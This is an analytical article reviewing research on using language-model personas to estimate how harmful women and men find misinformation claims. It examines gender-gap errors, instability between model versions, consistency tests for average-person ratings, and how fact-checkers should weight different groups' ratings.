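The expected gap is zero in the first comparison and the human gap in the second. Unlike the exaggeration statistic from 2024, g keeps its sign and is measured in points on the six-point scale. If a model rates a claim 4 in both roles, while women rate it 5 and men rate it 3, g is 0 − 2, or −2.

The researchers then averaged g over the claims in a topic, giving each claim a weight, and tested whether the average differed from zero:

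- weight of a claim: w = (n_women × n_men) / (n_women + n_men)
- weighted average: ḡ = Σwg / Σw
- standard error: SE = √[Σw(g − ḡ)² / ((Σw − 1) × Σw)]
- test statistic: t = ḡ / SE, with Σw − 1 degrees of freedom

Here n_women and n_men are the numbers of answers in each role. Ten answers in each role give a weight of 5, while 18 in one and 2 in the other give only 1.8, because the smaller group limits how precisely the gap can be estimated. The standard error is larger when the model's errors vary more from claim to claim, for example when it overshoots on some claims and undershoots on others.

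The formula uses the sum of the weights in place of the number of observations. With a weight of 5 each, the 19 abortion claims would count as 95 observations, and the standard error would be less than half as large as if each claim counted once. However, the published significance levels don't seem to come from this calculation. GPT-3.5's June 2023 error of 1.65 points on abortion is significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. With 95 observations, that would require g to have a standard deviation of at least 6 points, which is hardly credible on a scale from 1 to 6. With 19 observations, the standard deviation would need to be 2.4 to 3.3 points. The published p-values are therefore probably larger than the formula would give, although they still don't account for the same few people rating many of the claims.

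### Checking the gaps against expectations

None of the nine models met both expectations:

| Model | Gap on attention checks | Gap on abortion claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.45 | 3.42 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.36 | 2.05 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | −0.10 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3 | −0.29 | 0.13 |
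| Mistral Large | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.53 (n.s.) |
| Titan | 0.33 | 0.61 |

A positive number means the model rated the claims as more harmful when answering as a woman, and "n.s." marks gaps that do not differ significantly from zero. GPT-4 and Mistral Large were the only models without a significant gap on the attention checks, and they had no significant gap on abortion either.

The size of a model's gender gap is more informative than whether the model passed. On abortion, Llama 3 passed with a gap of 0.13 points. Mistral Large's gap was four times as large, but it failed because its gaps varied more from claim to claim. GPT-4.1 failed on the attention checks with a gap of 0.12 points, which is too small to affect most decisions.

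Neumann and colleagues give examples in the 2025 version of their paper that show where the larger errors come from. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 rated "A circle is round" 1 as a man and 1.71 as a woman, and "Diamonds are very expensive" 1 as a man and 3.14 as a woman. Associating diamonds with exploitative mining wouldn't explain the difference between the two personas. Titan rated the claim that radio waves can spread all diseases 1 as a man and 6 as a woman. If the 26 attention checks had equal weight, this one claim would contribute 0.19 points to the average gap, more than half of Titan's 0.33.

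### Checking the gaps against the human ratings

Each model's figures imply the human gap on abortion, which the main results don't report. GPT-3.5's June 2023 gap was 3.42 points, 1.65 wider than the human gap, which puts the human gap at 1.77. GPT-4.1's gap was 0.43 points, 1.34 narrower than the human gap, which also gives 1.77. The other models' figures give the same result to within 0.02. The average ratings in the supplement, 4.93 for women and 3.18 for men, are consistent with this, since they are 1.75 apart.

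For the other topics, adding each model's error to the difference between women's and men's average ratings gives an estimate of its gap. The claims' weights could shift these estimates by a tenth of a point or so. In the table, the error is in parentheses after the gap:

| | Abortion | Black Americans | Illegal immigration | LGBTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.77 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
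| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 3.42 (+1.65) | 2.9 (+1.72) | 2.1 (+0.92) | 1.7 (+0.66) |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 2.05 (+0.28) | 1.5 (+0.35) | 0.1 (−1.06) | −0.4 (−1.37) |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 2.37 (+0.60) | 1.5 (+0.39) | 0.5 (−0.61) | 0.6 (−0.37) |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 (−1.70) | −0.2 (−1.28) | −0.3 (−1.42) | 0.1 (−0.92) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 (−1.34) | 0.1 (−1.01) | 0.1 (−1.05) | −0.1 (−1.06) |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 (−1.89) | 0.2 (−0.92) | 0.1 (−1.04) | 0.0 (−0.99) |
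| Llama 3 | 0.13 (−1.65) | 0.0 (−1.09) | 0.3 (−0.80) | −0.1 (−1.08) |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 (−1.24) | −0.8 (−1.92) | 0.7 (−0.43) | 0.0 (−0.99) |
| Titan | 0.61 (−1.16) | 0.2 (−0.97) | 0.4 (−0.71) | −0.1 (−1.10) |

All 24 errors of the six models outside the GPT-3.5 family are negative, and all but one (Mistral Large on immigration) are significant. Neumann and colleagues call this narrowing erosion. On LGBTQ claims, all six models had gaps within about a tenth of a point of zero. Mistral Large reversed the gap on claims about Black Americans, rating them more harmful when answering as a man than as a woman.

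The 23 significant results are not independent of one another. When a model gives the same rating in both roles, its error equals the human gap with the sign reversed. If the workers' gap on a topic is unusually wide, all six models will therefore seem to narrow it.

GPT-3.5 exaggerated the gender gap most consistently on topics where women and men largely agreed. In June 2023 its gap was 1.86 points too wide on health and science, 1.68 on US politics and 1.59 on entertainment. The newer models did much better on most of these topics, but a model that gives nearly the same rating in both roles will do well wherever people agree, whether or not it has learned anything about them. On health and science, where women and men barely differed, GPT-4.1's ratings in the two roles were still about 0.6 points apart, a wider gap than it showed on abortion.

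Entertainment is an exception because a positive error there doesn't necessarily mean exaggeration. Men rated these claims as slightly more harmful than women did (1.36 compared with 1.04), so a model with no gender gap at all would have an error of about +0.3. All nine models have significant positive errors on this topic. GPT-4's error of +0.35 is a case of erosion, since its ratings show almost no gender gap.

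The researchers also found that a model's gap in the first comparison predicts the direction of its error in the second, and they suggest running the first comparison before collecting human ratings. On abortion this follows from arithmetic, because the error is the gap minus 1.77. The evidence from other topics is more useful, because the GPT-3.5 models, which had by far the widest gaps on abortion, were also the ones that exaggerated on US politics and the weather.

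Neumann and colleagues consider exaggeration worse for a fact-checking organization on a topic where people agree than on one known to be divisive. Erosion could instead hide claims that women find especially harmful. An organization that looked for such claims by comparing GPT-5-mini's two personas would find almost none about abortion, and might conclude that none exist.

### Changes between versions and prompts

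OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo twice between June 2023 and January 2024. Users might reasonably expect such an update to make the model safer or more reliable without changing its estimates of how harmful women or men find a claim. Neumann and colleagues tested this in the 2025 version of their paper by giving all three versions of the model the same prompts.

The ratings changed a lot between versions, especially those of the man persona. On LGBTQ claims, the man persona's ratings rose 1.86 points in the November version and fell 1.07 in the January one, while the woman persona's stayed stable. On claims about Black Americans, they rose 2.05 points from the first version to the last, compared with 0.50 for the woman persona. On abortion, the man persona's ratings shifted by 1.25 points between June and November and the woman persona's by only 0.11. Since the gap narrowed by 1.37 points, the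 man persona's ratings must have risen toward the woman persona's. On immigration, the woman persona's ratings changed more, falling 1.05 points between June and January while the man persona's rose 0.39.

An organization that measured the error once could not have relied on that measurement later. In June 2023 the gender gap on immigration was 0.92 points too wide, so subtracting 0.92 would have corrected it on average. By November the gap was 1.06 points too narrow, and the same correction would have nearly doubled the error.

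Ratings from the neutral prompt also changed between June and January, rising by 1.82 points for immigration claims and changing by 0.55 for the attention checks. Immigration claims could have moved up a fact-checker's list even though neither the claims nor the prompt had changed. Such instability also occurs outside harm ratings. Earlier research found that two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed on 27 percent of the multiple-choice answers in OpinionQA, a set of questions from opinion polls.

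Rewording the prompt can turn exaggeration into erosion as well. The results above come from the fill-in prompt. Neumann and colleagues repeated the comparison for five models with the options prompt. They report these errors in standard deviations instead of points:

| Error on abortion, in standard deviations | Fill-in prompt | Options prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | +1.14 | +0.42 |
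| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | +0.10 (n.s.) | −0.77 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | +0.32 (n.s.) | −0.41 |
| Mistral Large | −0.69 | −0.90 |
| Titan | −0.65 | −0.70 |

With the options prompt, two of the three GPT-3.5 versions eroded the gender gap on abortion, so the paper's summary that older models exaggerate gaps and newer ones erode them is too simple. The dates don't quite fit either, since OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023, before any of these GPT-3.5 versions. The results vary by model family and prompt, and only loosely by age.

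### Whether the newer models are refusing to disagree

Neumann and colleagues suggest that the newer models may be implicitly refusing to show disagreement between women and men. Unlike GPT-3.5's open refusals, an implicit refusal would still produce a rating, but it would be the same in the female and male roles.

Some models gave a claim the same rating whether they answered as a man or as a woman. Llama 3 rated the claim that abortion always causes infertility 6 in both roles, and the claim about Stacey Abrams and inflation 4. Mistral Large gave the claim about minors in Minnesota a 5 both times, and Titan gave the claim about troops' abortions a 1. These ratings were not clustered in the middle of the scale, where a person avoiding a sensitive question might answer.

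There are at least two other explanations. A model may rate some claims too high to leave room for a gap. If Llama 3 gives the infertility claim a 6, the top of the scale, when answering as a man, it cannot give a higher rating as a woman. Or its ratings may be forecasts of harm, which should not change with the persona because how likely a claim is to harm one group more than another does not depend on who is answering. In that case the model would be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended, and would not be avoiding anything.

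Comparing topics can help distinguish these explanations. A model that avoids showing disagreement on sensitive topics should still produce gaps on harmless ones. GPT-4.1 partly fits this pattern, with gaps of about 0.6 points on health and 0.4 on US politics but only about 0.1 on immigration and claims about Black Americans. But the sensitive claims also tend to get higher ratings, so a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. Comparing only claims that the man persona rates 3 or 4 would largely remove that problem.

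Another test is to ask the model directly whether women or men would rate a claim higher, and by how much. Suppose it gives an abortion claim the same rating when playing a woman and when playing a man. If it predicts that women would rate the claim one point higher, it is not applying that prediction when it plays a persona. If it predicts no difference, the equal ratings match its prediction, so it is not suppressing a gap.

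A third test would compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with the same model after training as an assistant. If the gap is present before that training and absent afterward, the training removed it. Neumann and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions and left base models to future work. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) uses a suitable design to find where in training a model's responses to sensitive characteristics weaken. It tests Llama 3.1 8B in three conditions: the base model with a text-completion prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with its usual chat format. This separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. The design cannot show which part of post-training is responsible, because the public post-trained model was trained on both example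 answers and human preferences.

Results from a related task give the idea some support. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), naming a demographic group in the prompt brought base models closer to that group's judgments, but on average it did not help post-trained models. On one task it moved several of them further from the named group. Post-trained models also tend to put most of their probability on one or two answers, which makes it harder for a persona to change the answer even if nothing in the training discouraged disagreement. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several recent studies that found "persona collapse", in which post-trained models give similar answers whichever identity the prompt assigns.

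*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares 37 models with human survey respondents, suggests that any such reluctance does not extend to all group differences. Changing a simulated respondent from a manager to a non-manager moved the answers by about half a standard deviation, which on average matched the human difference. In every model, changing the gender had less effect than changing the role or the education level. But women and men in the human sample did not differ significantly on any measure, so a small effect was appropriate, and the models' effect was still slightly too large. A weak response to gender is evidence of reluctance only if people of different genders disagree.

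The clearest counterexample is *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the profiles of real survey respondents. Demographics predicted all four models' answers more strongly than they predicted real people's opinions. In the American data, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones, and often worse.

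This does not directly contradict the finding of erosion, because the two studies measure different things. The share of variation that a characteristic explains depends on both the gap between groups and how much members of the same group differ. Suppose two equally large groups have means one point apart. Group membership explains 10 percent of the variation if answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, but 50 percent if the standard deviation is 0.5, although the gap is the same. A model can therefore make each group too uniform without making the groups' means too far apart.

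Chen and colleagues found the largest distortions for political views and country, and their profiles listed several characteristics, whereas the harm prompts mentioned only gender. The models they tested clearly did not suppress disagreement between liberals and conservatives in general. Running the harm question with a Democrat and a Republican persona would show whether the gaps are missing only for gender or for the harm question more broadly. If the models that lacked gender gaps produced wide party gaps on abortion claims, a general tendency to suppress disagreement would be an unlikely explanation for the missing gender gaps.

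### Whether the human gap is too wide

The finding of erosion assumes that 1.77 points is a fair estimate of the gap between American women and men in how harmful they consider abortion claims. The estimate is imprecise even for people like these workers. If each of the 180 ratings had come from a different person, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 2.2 points. If instead nine women and 18 men each rated about the same number of claims, and half the variance in ratings came from some people rating claims as more harmful overall than others did, the interval would widen to about 0.8 to 2.7 points.

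The 2020 ANES survey of voters gives some idea of how far women and men disagree about abortion nationally. One way to put its percentages in the same unit as the harm ratings is to assume that attitudes to abortion rights follow a normal curve with the same spread for women and men, and that everyone beyond a certain cut-off says they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced those rights. In the survey, 51.4 percent of women and 42.8 percent of men said they would be upset. This puts the women's average 0.04 standard deviations above the cut-off and the men's 0.18 below it, a gap of about 0.22. The same calculation for those who would be pleased gives an even smaller gap, 0.07.

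Individual harm ratings of abortion claims have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points within each gender, so the crowd workers' gap of 1.77 is a little over one standard deviation. That is almost five times the ANES gap. The same calculation for the other topics gives a similar picture:

| Topic | Gap in harm ratings, standard deviations | Gap in ANES answers, standard deviations | ANES gap converted to points on the harm scale |
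|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Black Americans | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| LGBTQ | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.3 |

The rows use the shares of people who would be upset about reduced abortion rights, who think the federal government treats white people better, who favor eventual citizenship, with or without conditions, for unauthorized immigrants, and who favor letting people use bathrooms that match their gender identity.

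More recent polls on abortion narrow the discrepancy but don't remove it. The 9-point gap in Pew's January 2026 survey implies a gap of 0.23 standard deviations. The 17-point gap in Gallup's May 2026 survey implies 0.43, or about 0.7 points on the harm scale, which is still less than half of 1.77.

The polls ask about policy rather than harm, so they don't predict the national gap in harm ratings. Among the workers, women and men gave nearly identical ratings to the health claims and attention checks, so the gap between them isn't just due to women choosing higher numbers. But the women also rated claims about immigration and Black Americans about one point more harmful than the men did, even though women are not the main group at risk from those claims. That might reflect a general difference between American women and men, but in a sample this small, a few strongly progressive women could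 produce the same pattern.

If the national gap on abortion claims were about 0.4 points, the models would rank very differently for accuracy. GPT-4.1, with a gap of 0.43, would be almost right. The gaps for Mistral Large and Titan would be slightly too wide, and those for GPT-4 and Llama 3 would be too narrow by about 0.3 points instead of about 1.7. The November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, whose gaps did not differ significantly from the workers', would be too wide by 1.6 and 2 points. The June 2023 version's gap is too wide whether the national gap is 0.4 points or the same as the workers'. On US politics, the gaps for all three GPT-3.5 versions are also too wide, unless the national gap is much wider than the workers'.

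A fairly small national survey could easily distinguish a gender gap of 0.4 points from one of 1.77. If 200 women and 200 men each rated all 19 abortion claims, and their ratings varied about as much as the workers' did, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.12 points.

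## Asking a model for the average person's rating

A fact-checking organization that serves the general public might want to ask a model for the average person's rating of a claim instead of a man's or a woman's. It can detect some errors in the model's answer without a survey, because an average has to be consistent with the ratings of the groups it covers. Neumann and colleagues based two tests on this requirement, and the models they examined failed both in most cases.

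### Why an average must lie between the groups

Suppose a population consists of men and women, and q is the men's share. If men's mean rating of a claim is m and women's is w, the population mean is:

a = q × m + (1 − q) × w

When q is 0, everyone is a woman and the mean is w. As q rises to 1, the mean moves steadily to m. Because q is a share, it can't be below 0 or above 1, so the mean is never outside the range from w to m.

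Solving the equation for q gives the mixture weight, the share of men's ratings in the blend that would produce the model's average:

q = (a − w) / (m − w)

If a model rates a claim 3 as a man, 4 as a woman and 5 as an average person, the third rating is a weighted average of the first two only if the weight on men is (5 − 4) / (3 − 4), or −1, and the weight on women is 2. These weights should be the shares of men and women in the population, which can't be negative, so at least one of the three ratings must be wrong, though the calculation doesn't show which.

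The formula leaves out people who are neither men nor women, but their omission can't explain an error this large. If they made up 2 percent of the population and all rated the claim 6, while the rest were split evenly between men who rated it 3 and women who rated it 4, the mean would be 3.55.

### The weak test and the strong test

Neumann and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3, Mistral Large, Titan and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. Each model rated the claims on four divisive topics as a man, as a woman, and under four wordings that name no gender, which gives 96 combinations of model, topic and genderless wording. The researchers asked for an average person's view in only one of these four wordings. The other three could be read as requests for the model's own estimate of the harm, which doesn't have to lie between men's and women's opinions.

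The weak test requires the average to fall between the two personas' ratings on a large enough share of a topic's claims. The researchers tried thresholds of 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent. To allow for chance, they redrew each model's answers at random 10,000 times and recalculated the share each time. A combination fails only if the share reaches the threshold in very few of these repetitions.

The strong test requires a single mixture weight to fit all the claims in a topic, because the makeup of a population doesn't change from one claim to the next. Suppose a model rates each of two claims 3 when answering as a man and 5 when answering as a woman. Asked for the average person's rating, it gives 3.2 for the first claim and 4.8 for the second. Both fall between the two personas' ratings, but the first implies a population that is 90 percent men and the second implies one that is 10 percent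 men, so no single weight fits both.

The researchers tested 21 weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ruled a weight out if the claims' own weights were further from it than random draws from the corresponding blend of men's and women's answers would explain. Because they tested so many weights, they required a p-value below 0.0025 to rule one out. A combination passes if at least one weight is not ruled out. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) uses a related check on finer groups, defined by sex, race, education and religion together.

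Neumann and colleagues consider the weak test sufficient for exploratory work, but recommend the strong one when organizations use the ratings to decide how fact-checkers spend their time. For example, an organization might look for claims that women rate well above the average. If the average reflects mostly men's views on one claim and mostly women's on another, the same difference doesn't mean the same thing for both claims.

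### How the six models did

At the 80 percent threshold, 12 of the 96 combinations passed the weak test. At 90 percent, 2 did. The strong test had 19 passes. This table gives the weights on men that survived it:

| Model | Abortion | Black Americans | Illegal immigration | LGBTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0–0.55 or 0–0.85, depending on wording | None | None | None |
| GPT-4.1 | None | None | One wording passed | None |
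| GPT-5-mini | None | None | Passed | Passed |
| Llama 3 | None | 0–0.5 | 0.95–1 | None |
| Mistral Large | None | None | None | None |
| Titan | None | 0–1, one wording | None | 0–1, two wordings |

On abortion, only GPT-3.5 passed the strong test, and the other five models did not pass the weak test at any threshold. On immigration, one wording passed the weak test for GPT-4.1 and two did for Llama 3. The models did somewhat better on LGBTQ claims, where all four wordings passed for Llama 3 and one each passed for GPT-5-mini and Titan. Most of these passes were only at the 70 percent threshold. GPT-3.5 passed at that threshold on three of the four topics, but only when the prompt mentioned an average person.

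Some of the passes mean little. For Titan, the test ruled out no weight from 0 to 1, so its average could represent a population of only women, only men or any mix of the two. This happens when answers vary so much compared with the gap between the personas that the test can't distinguish one blend from another. This variation also helps explain why more combinations passed the strong test than the weak test at 80 percent, even though a weight that truly fitted every claim would put every average between the personas.

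Llama 3's result on immigration is more precise but hardly better, because its average-person ratings gave at least 95 percent of the weight to its ratings as a man. Men make up about half of American adults, so a test for the American public should fix the weight near 0.5 instead of accepting any weight that fits. GPT-3.5's range on abortion includes 0.5, but its averages may still differ from the public's, since the weight compares them only with the model's own personas. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5's neutral ratings of abortion claims were closer to real men's than to real women's.

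Neither test supports Neumann and colleagues' further statement that 80 percent of models produced averages more extreme than both groups' ratings. The figure matches the share of combinations that failed the strong test, 77 of 96, but the two claims with averages of 3.2 and 4.8 would fail that test although neither average is extreme. A combination that fails the weak test at the 80 percent threshold might still have put the average between the personas on 60 percent of the claims. The share of individual averages outside that range could therefore be well below 80 percent.

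### When the two personas nearly agree

A more serious objection to the tests is that the weight can look extreme when the average person's rating is only slightly outside the range between the man's and the woman's. Suppose a model's ratings average 4.00 as a man, 4.07 as a woman and 4.20 as an average person. The weight on men is 0.13 / −0.07, or about −1.9, which looks worse than the −1 in the earlier example, but the average person's rating is only 0.13 points above the woman's. With 15 answers per prompt, this would happen if every answer were 4 except for one 5 from the woman persona and three from the average person.

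Newer models are especially prone to this problem because their personas differ so little on divisive topics. A model could draw its answers from the same distribution whether it is playing a man, a woman or an average person. It would be perfectly consistent, but each of the three sample means would be equally likely to be the middle one. Apart from ties, the average person's mean would therefore fall between the other two on only about a third of the claims. On a topic with 14 claims, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of falling between them on at least 70 percent.

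The formula also fails when both personas give the same mean, because it divides by zero. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers handled these ties by setting the weight to the average minus the personas' shared rating. With both personas at 4, an average of 4.5 would get a weight of 0.5 and count as consistent, while an average of 3.5 would get −0.5 and fail. If the later analysis kept this rule, some of its passes are doubtful, as are some of its failures.

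A tolerance measured in points would fix both problems. An average could pass if it came within a quarter of a point of the range between the personas, so in the example any average from 3.75 to 4.32 would pass. Few decisions about what to check should depend on a smaller difference. Measuring a difference that small would take more answers, though. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two means of 10 answers has a standard error of 0.22, almost as large as the tolerance. With 50 answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.10.

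The strong test can use points too. For any proposed weight q₀, the distance between the model's average and the blend is:

a − [q₀ × m + (1 − q₀) × w] = (q − q₀) × (m − w)

When the gap between the personas is narrow, a small miss in the rating produces a large error in the weight. Multiplying that error by the gap corrects for this. In the example, an even blend would be 4.035, and the average is 0.165 points from it.

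Ratings of 3 for the man, 4 for the woman and 5 for the average person should fail under any sensible tolerance. But pass rates count a miss of that size the same as a miss of a tenth of a point, so it is unclear how many failures would remain if small misses were allowed. Some probably would, because GPT-3.5's personas were about 1.5 points apart on claims about Black Americans, and still no single weight fit under any wording. Even a small miss can be informative if it persists with more answers, because it means the words "average person" change the rating more than gender does.

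The way models choose answers can also create inconsistencies. These experiments used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, so common answers become more common. Suppose a model gives men a 55 percent chance of answering 2 and women a 55 percent chance of answering 3, with the remaining 45 percent in each group on 5. In an even mix of men and women, 5 is the most common answer at 45 percent, while 2 and 3 have 27.5 percent each. The original probabilities give consistent averages of 3.35 for men, 3.90 for women and about 3.63 for the whole population. After squaring, the averages are 3.20, 3.80 and 3.93, which is impossible because the population average can't be higher than the averages of both groups. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would avoid this distortion, but an organization that uses the distorted ratings still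 gets an impossible average.

### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

Neumann and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-3.5 with human ratings. They used 40 of the 160 claims for this and tested the model on the other 120. One method was fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. For each of the 40 claims, they trained the model on the mean rating from men, from women and from everyone, which made 120 training examples. The other method was to put rated claims into the prompt as examples, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the claim being rated.

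| Method | Weak test | Strong test | Expected gaps | Match with human gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, fill-in | 44% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Persona prompt, options | 44% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | 19% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Random examples | 56% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Similar examples | 88% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

These percentages come from very few cases. The weak test has 16 parts (four thresholds on each of four topics), so 19 percent is 3 passes and 88 percent is 14. The strong test covers four topics, so 25 and 50 percent differ by one topic. There are only two expectations about gaps, that there is none on the attention checks and some on abortion.

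Fine-tuning met both expectations and left no significant error in the gender gap on any of the ten topics. This improves on persona prompts, but the model was trained on ratings from the same group of workers whose ratings served as the benchmark. If the gap between women and men in that group is wider than the national one, the fine-tuned model's gap is also too wide. Fine-tuning also requires human ratings, about 400 at the dataset's average of 10 per claim.

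The mean of everyone's ratings always lies between men's and women's means, so every claim in the training data would have satisfied the condition of the weak test. The fine-tuned model's consistency was still poor. Its training presented the three means as separate examples and did not reward it for making them fit together on a new claim.

The training data may not have satisfied the strong test. If the researchers pooled all the ratings of each claim, a claim rated by six men and three women gave men a weight of 0.67, while a claim rated by five of each gave them a weight of 0.5. Showing the model similar examples might have a related effect. The averages in those examples lie between those of the groups, which would help with the weak test, but the examples change with every claim, so the weight can change too.

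An organization can get a consistent average much more simply by getting ratings from the two personas and calculating 0.5 × man + 0.5 × woman itself. The result passes both tests by construction, and it is clear which population it represents. However, it is only as accurate as the personas' ratings. If the two personas wrongly give the same rating, the average will equal that rating.

### What an average can hide

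*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) expresses the public's answer as a weighted sum of group answers, much like the formula for men and women. The weights are the groups' shares of the population, so the calculation needs a source for those shares. When a model supplies an average directly, no one knows whether it represents American adults, English speakers, people who write online or some other population. The groups also can't overlap. An organization can't simply add up the shares of women, Black Americans and Catholics, because many people belong to more than one of these groups.

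Averages of human ratings have this problem too, but we can see how much weight each group gets. Black workers gave about 2 percent of the ratings in the TopicMisinfo dataset. If they all rated a claim 6 and everyone else rated it 3, the average would be 3.06. Weighting Black workers at 13 percent, roughly their share of the population, would raise it to 3.39. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives age as another example, since most crowd workers are young and older adults can have different views on aging.

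*Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Even small or demographically skewed samples of the survey's respondents generally gave a more reliable estimate of the population's answers than the models did.

A correct average can also hide large errors about the groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, with 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other preferring option A. A model that reverses the groups gets the overall figure of 50 percent exactly right, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. The consistency tests wouldn't detect this kind of error. If women rate every claim 5 and men rate it 3, a model that predicts 3 for women, 5 for men and 4 for the average person passes both the weak and the strong test.

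When asked for the average person's rating, a model may also present one group's view as neutral. The clearest evidence comes from earlier work on images, described in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), in which the image generator Stable Diffusion responded to "a person" with pictures that most resembled light-skinned Western men. Llama 3's average on immigration looks like a similar case in text, since it was almost entirely its man persona's.

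Phrases such as "ordinary American" may also have political associations. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 30 highly partisan survey questions. When the person asking claimed to be "an ordinary American answering a survey", the normalized Wasserstein distance between Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and those of Democrats rose from 0.258 to 0.324. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell slightly, from 0.297 to 0.272. The phrase was therefore not neutral, but it didn't move every model's answers in the same direction. It also described the person asking, whereas a prompt for the average person's rating describes the person the model should imitate.

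Averaging the ratings of several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the models are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) models with independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

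Averaging numerical estimates from several models can leave most of their bias in place. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested up to 15 small models on questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. On three of the four sets of questions, averaging across models reduced bias by a factor of at most 1.04. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced bias by a factor of nearly 4.

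Choosing better or more varied models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The study of rough estimates found no clear effect of model family, so the benefit of using several developers' models probably depends on the task. *Plausible but Not Valid* concludes that the failures of models as survey respondents, including their similarity to each other, compound instead of canceling out.

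The harm ratings show the same pattern. On abortion, the gender gaps of the six models outside the GPT-3.5 family were 1.16 to 1.89 points narrower than the workers' gap. Averaging the six gives an error of −1.50, which is worse than each of the best three models alone. Adding the three GPT-3.5 versions reduces the error to −0.72, but only because some models overstated the gap and others understated it, so the result depends on how many of each are in the pool.

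### Whose ratings should count

Even an accurate population average might be the wrong measure for deciding which claims to check. Its advantage is that it counts everyone equally, so an organization doesn't have to decide who a claim affects, which can be contentious, and can defend its ranking to the whole public. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a philosopher and an economist, argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They accept equal votes in major elections because citizens have comparable stakes. By the same reasoning, equal weights are appropriate for a false claim about a tax that nearly everyone pays.

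The risks from a false claim that abortion causes infertility are shared much less equally. A woman who believes it may make a medical decision because of it, and few men face a comparable risk. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue similarly that members of the group targeted by offensive text are typically well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because it affects them most and they have relevant experience. A majority vote can hide their view when they are only a small fraction of the raters.

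Experience and stakes are different reasons to give some people's ratings more weight, and they can favor different people. If a rating is a forecast of the harm that a claim will cause, the people who forecast best should count most. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) describes a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. The ox had a true weight that anyone could check, but the paper argues that moral judgments have no such answer, and that averaging them often just returns the majority's view, such as prejudice against Roma in parts of Europe. Claim harm ratings combine a factual question, whether people will act on a false claim, with a moral judgment about how much a given harm should matter.

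Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of the public. Suppose 13 percent of the public rates a claim 6 and everyone else rates it 2. The average is 2.52, so the claim ranks behind one that everyone rates 3. If all the claims that especially worry the minority are rated this way, none of them will reach the top of the list, even though a proportional system would give the minority about one in eight of the top places.

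Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a similar effect in a model that averages the moral preferences of people in two groups. The minority won a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grew as the groups disagreed more. When people could misreport their preferences to get their way, the majority won every dispute in any stable outcome of the kind the researchers studied. This is a reason to be cautious about human raters who know how an organization will use their answers.

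The workers' ratings show how much the choice of weights can matter:

| Topic | 69% men, as in the dataset | Half men, half women | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Black Americans | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Abortion | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Illegal immigration | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

With equal weights, abortion claims rank third. If the organization uses women's ratings for abortion and equal weights for the other topics, abortion claims rank first, at 4.9. The rankings differ because they reflect different views about whether women should have more say than men on abortion misinformation.

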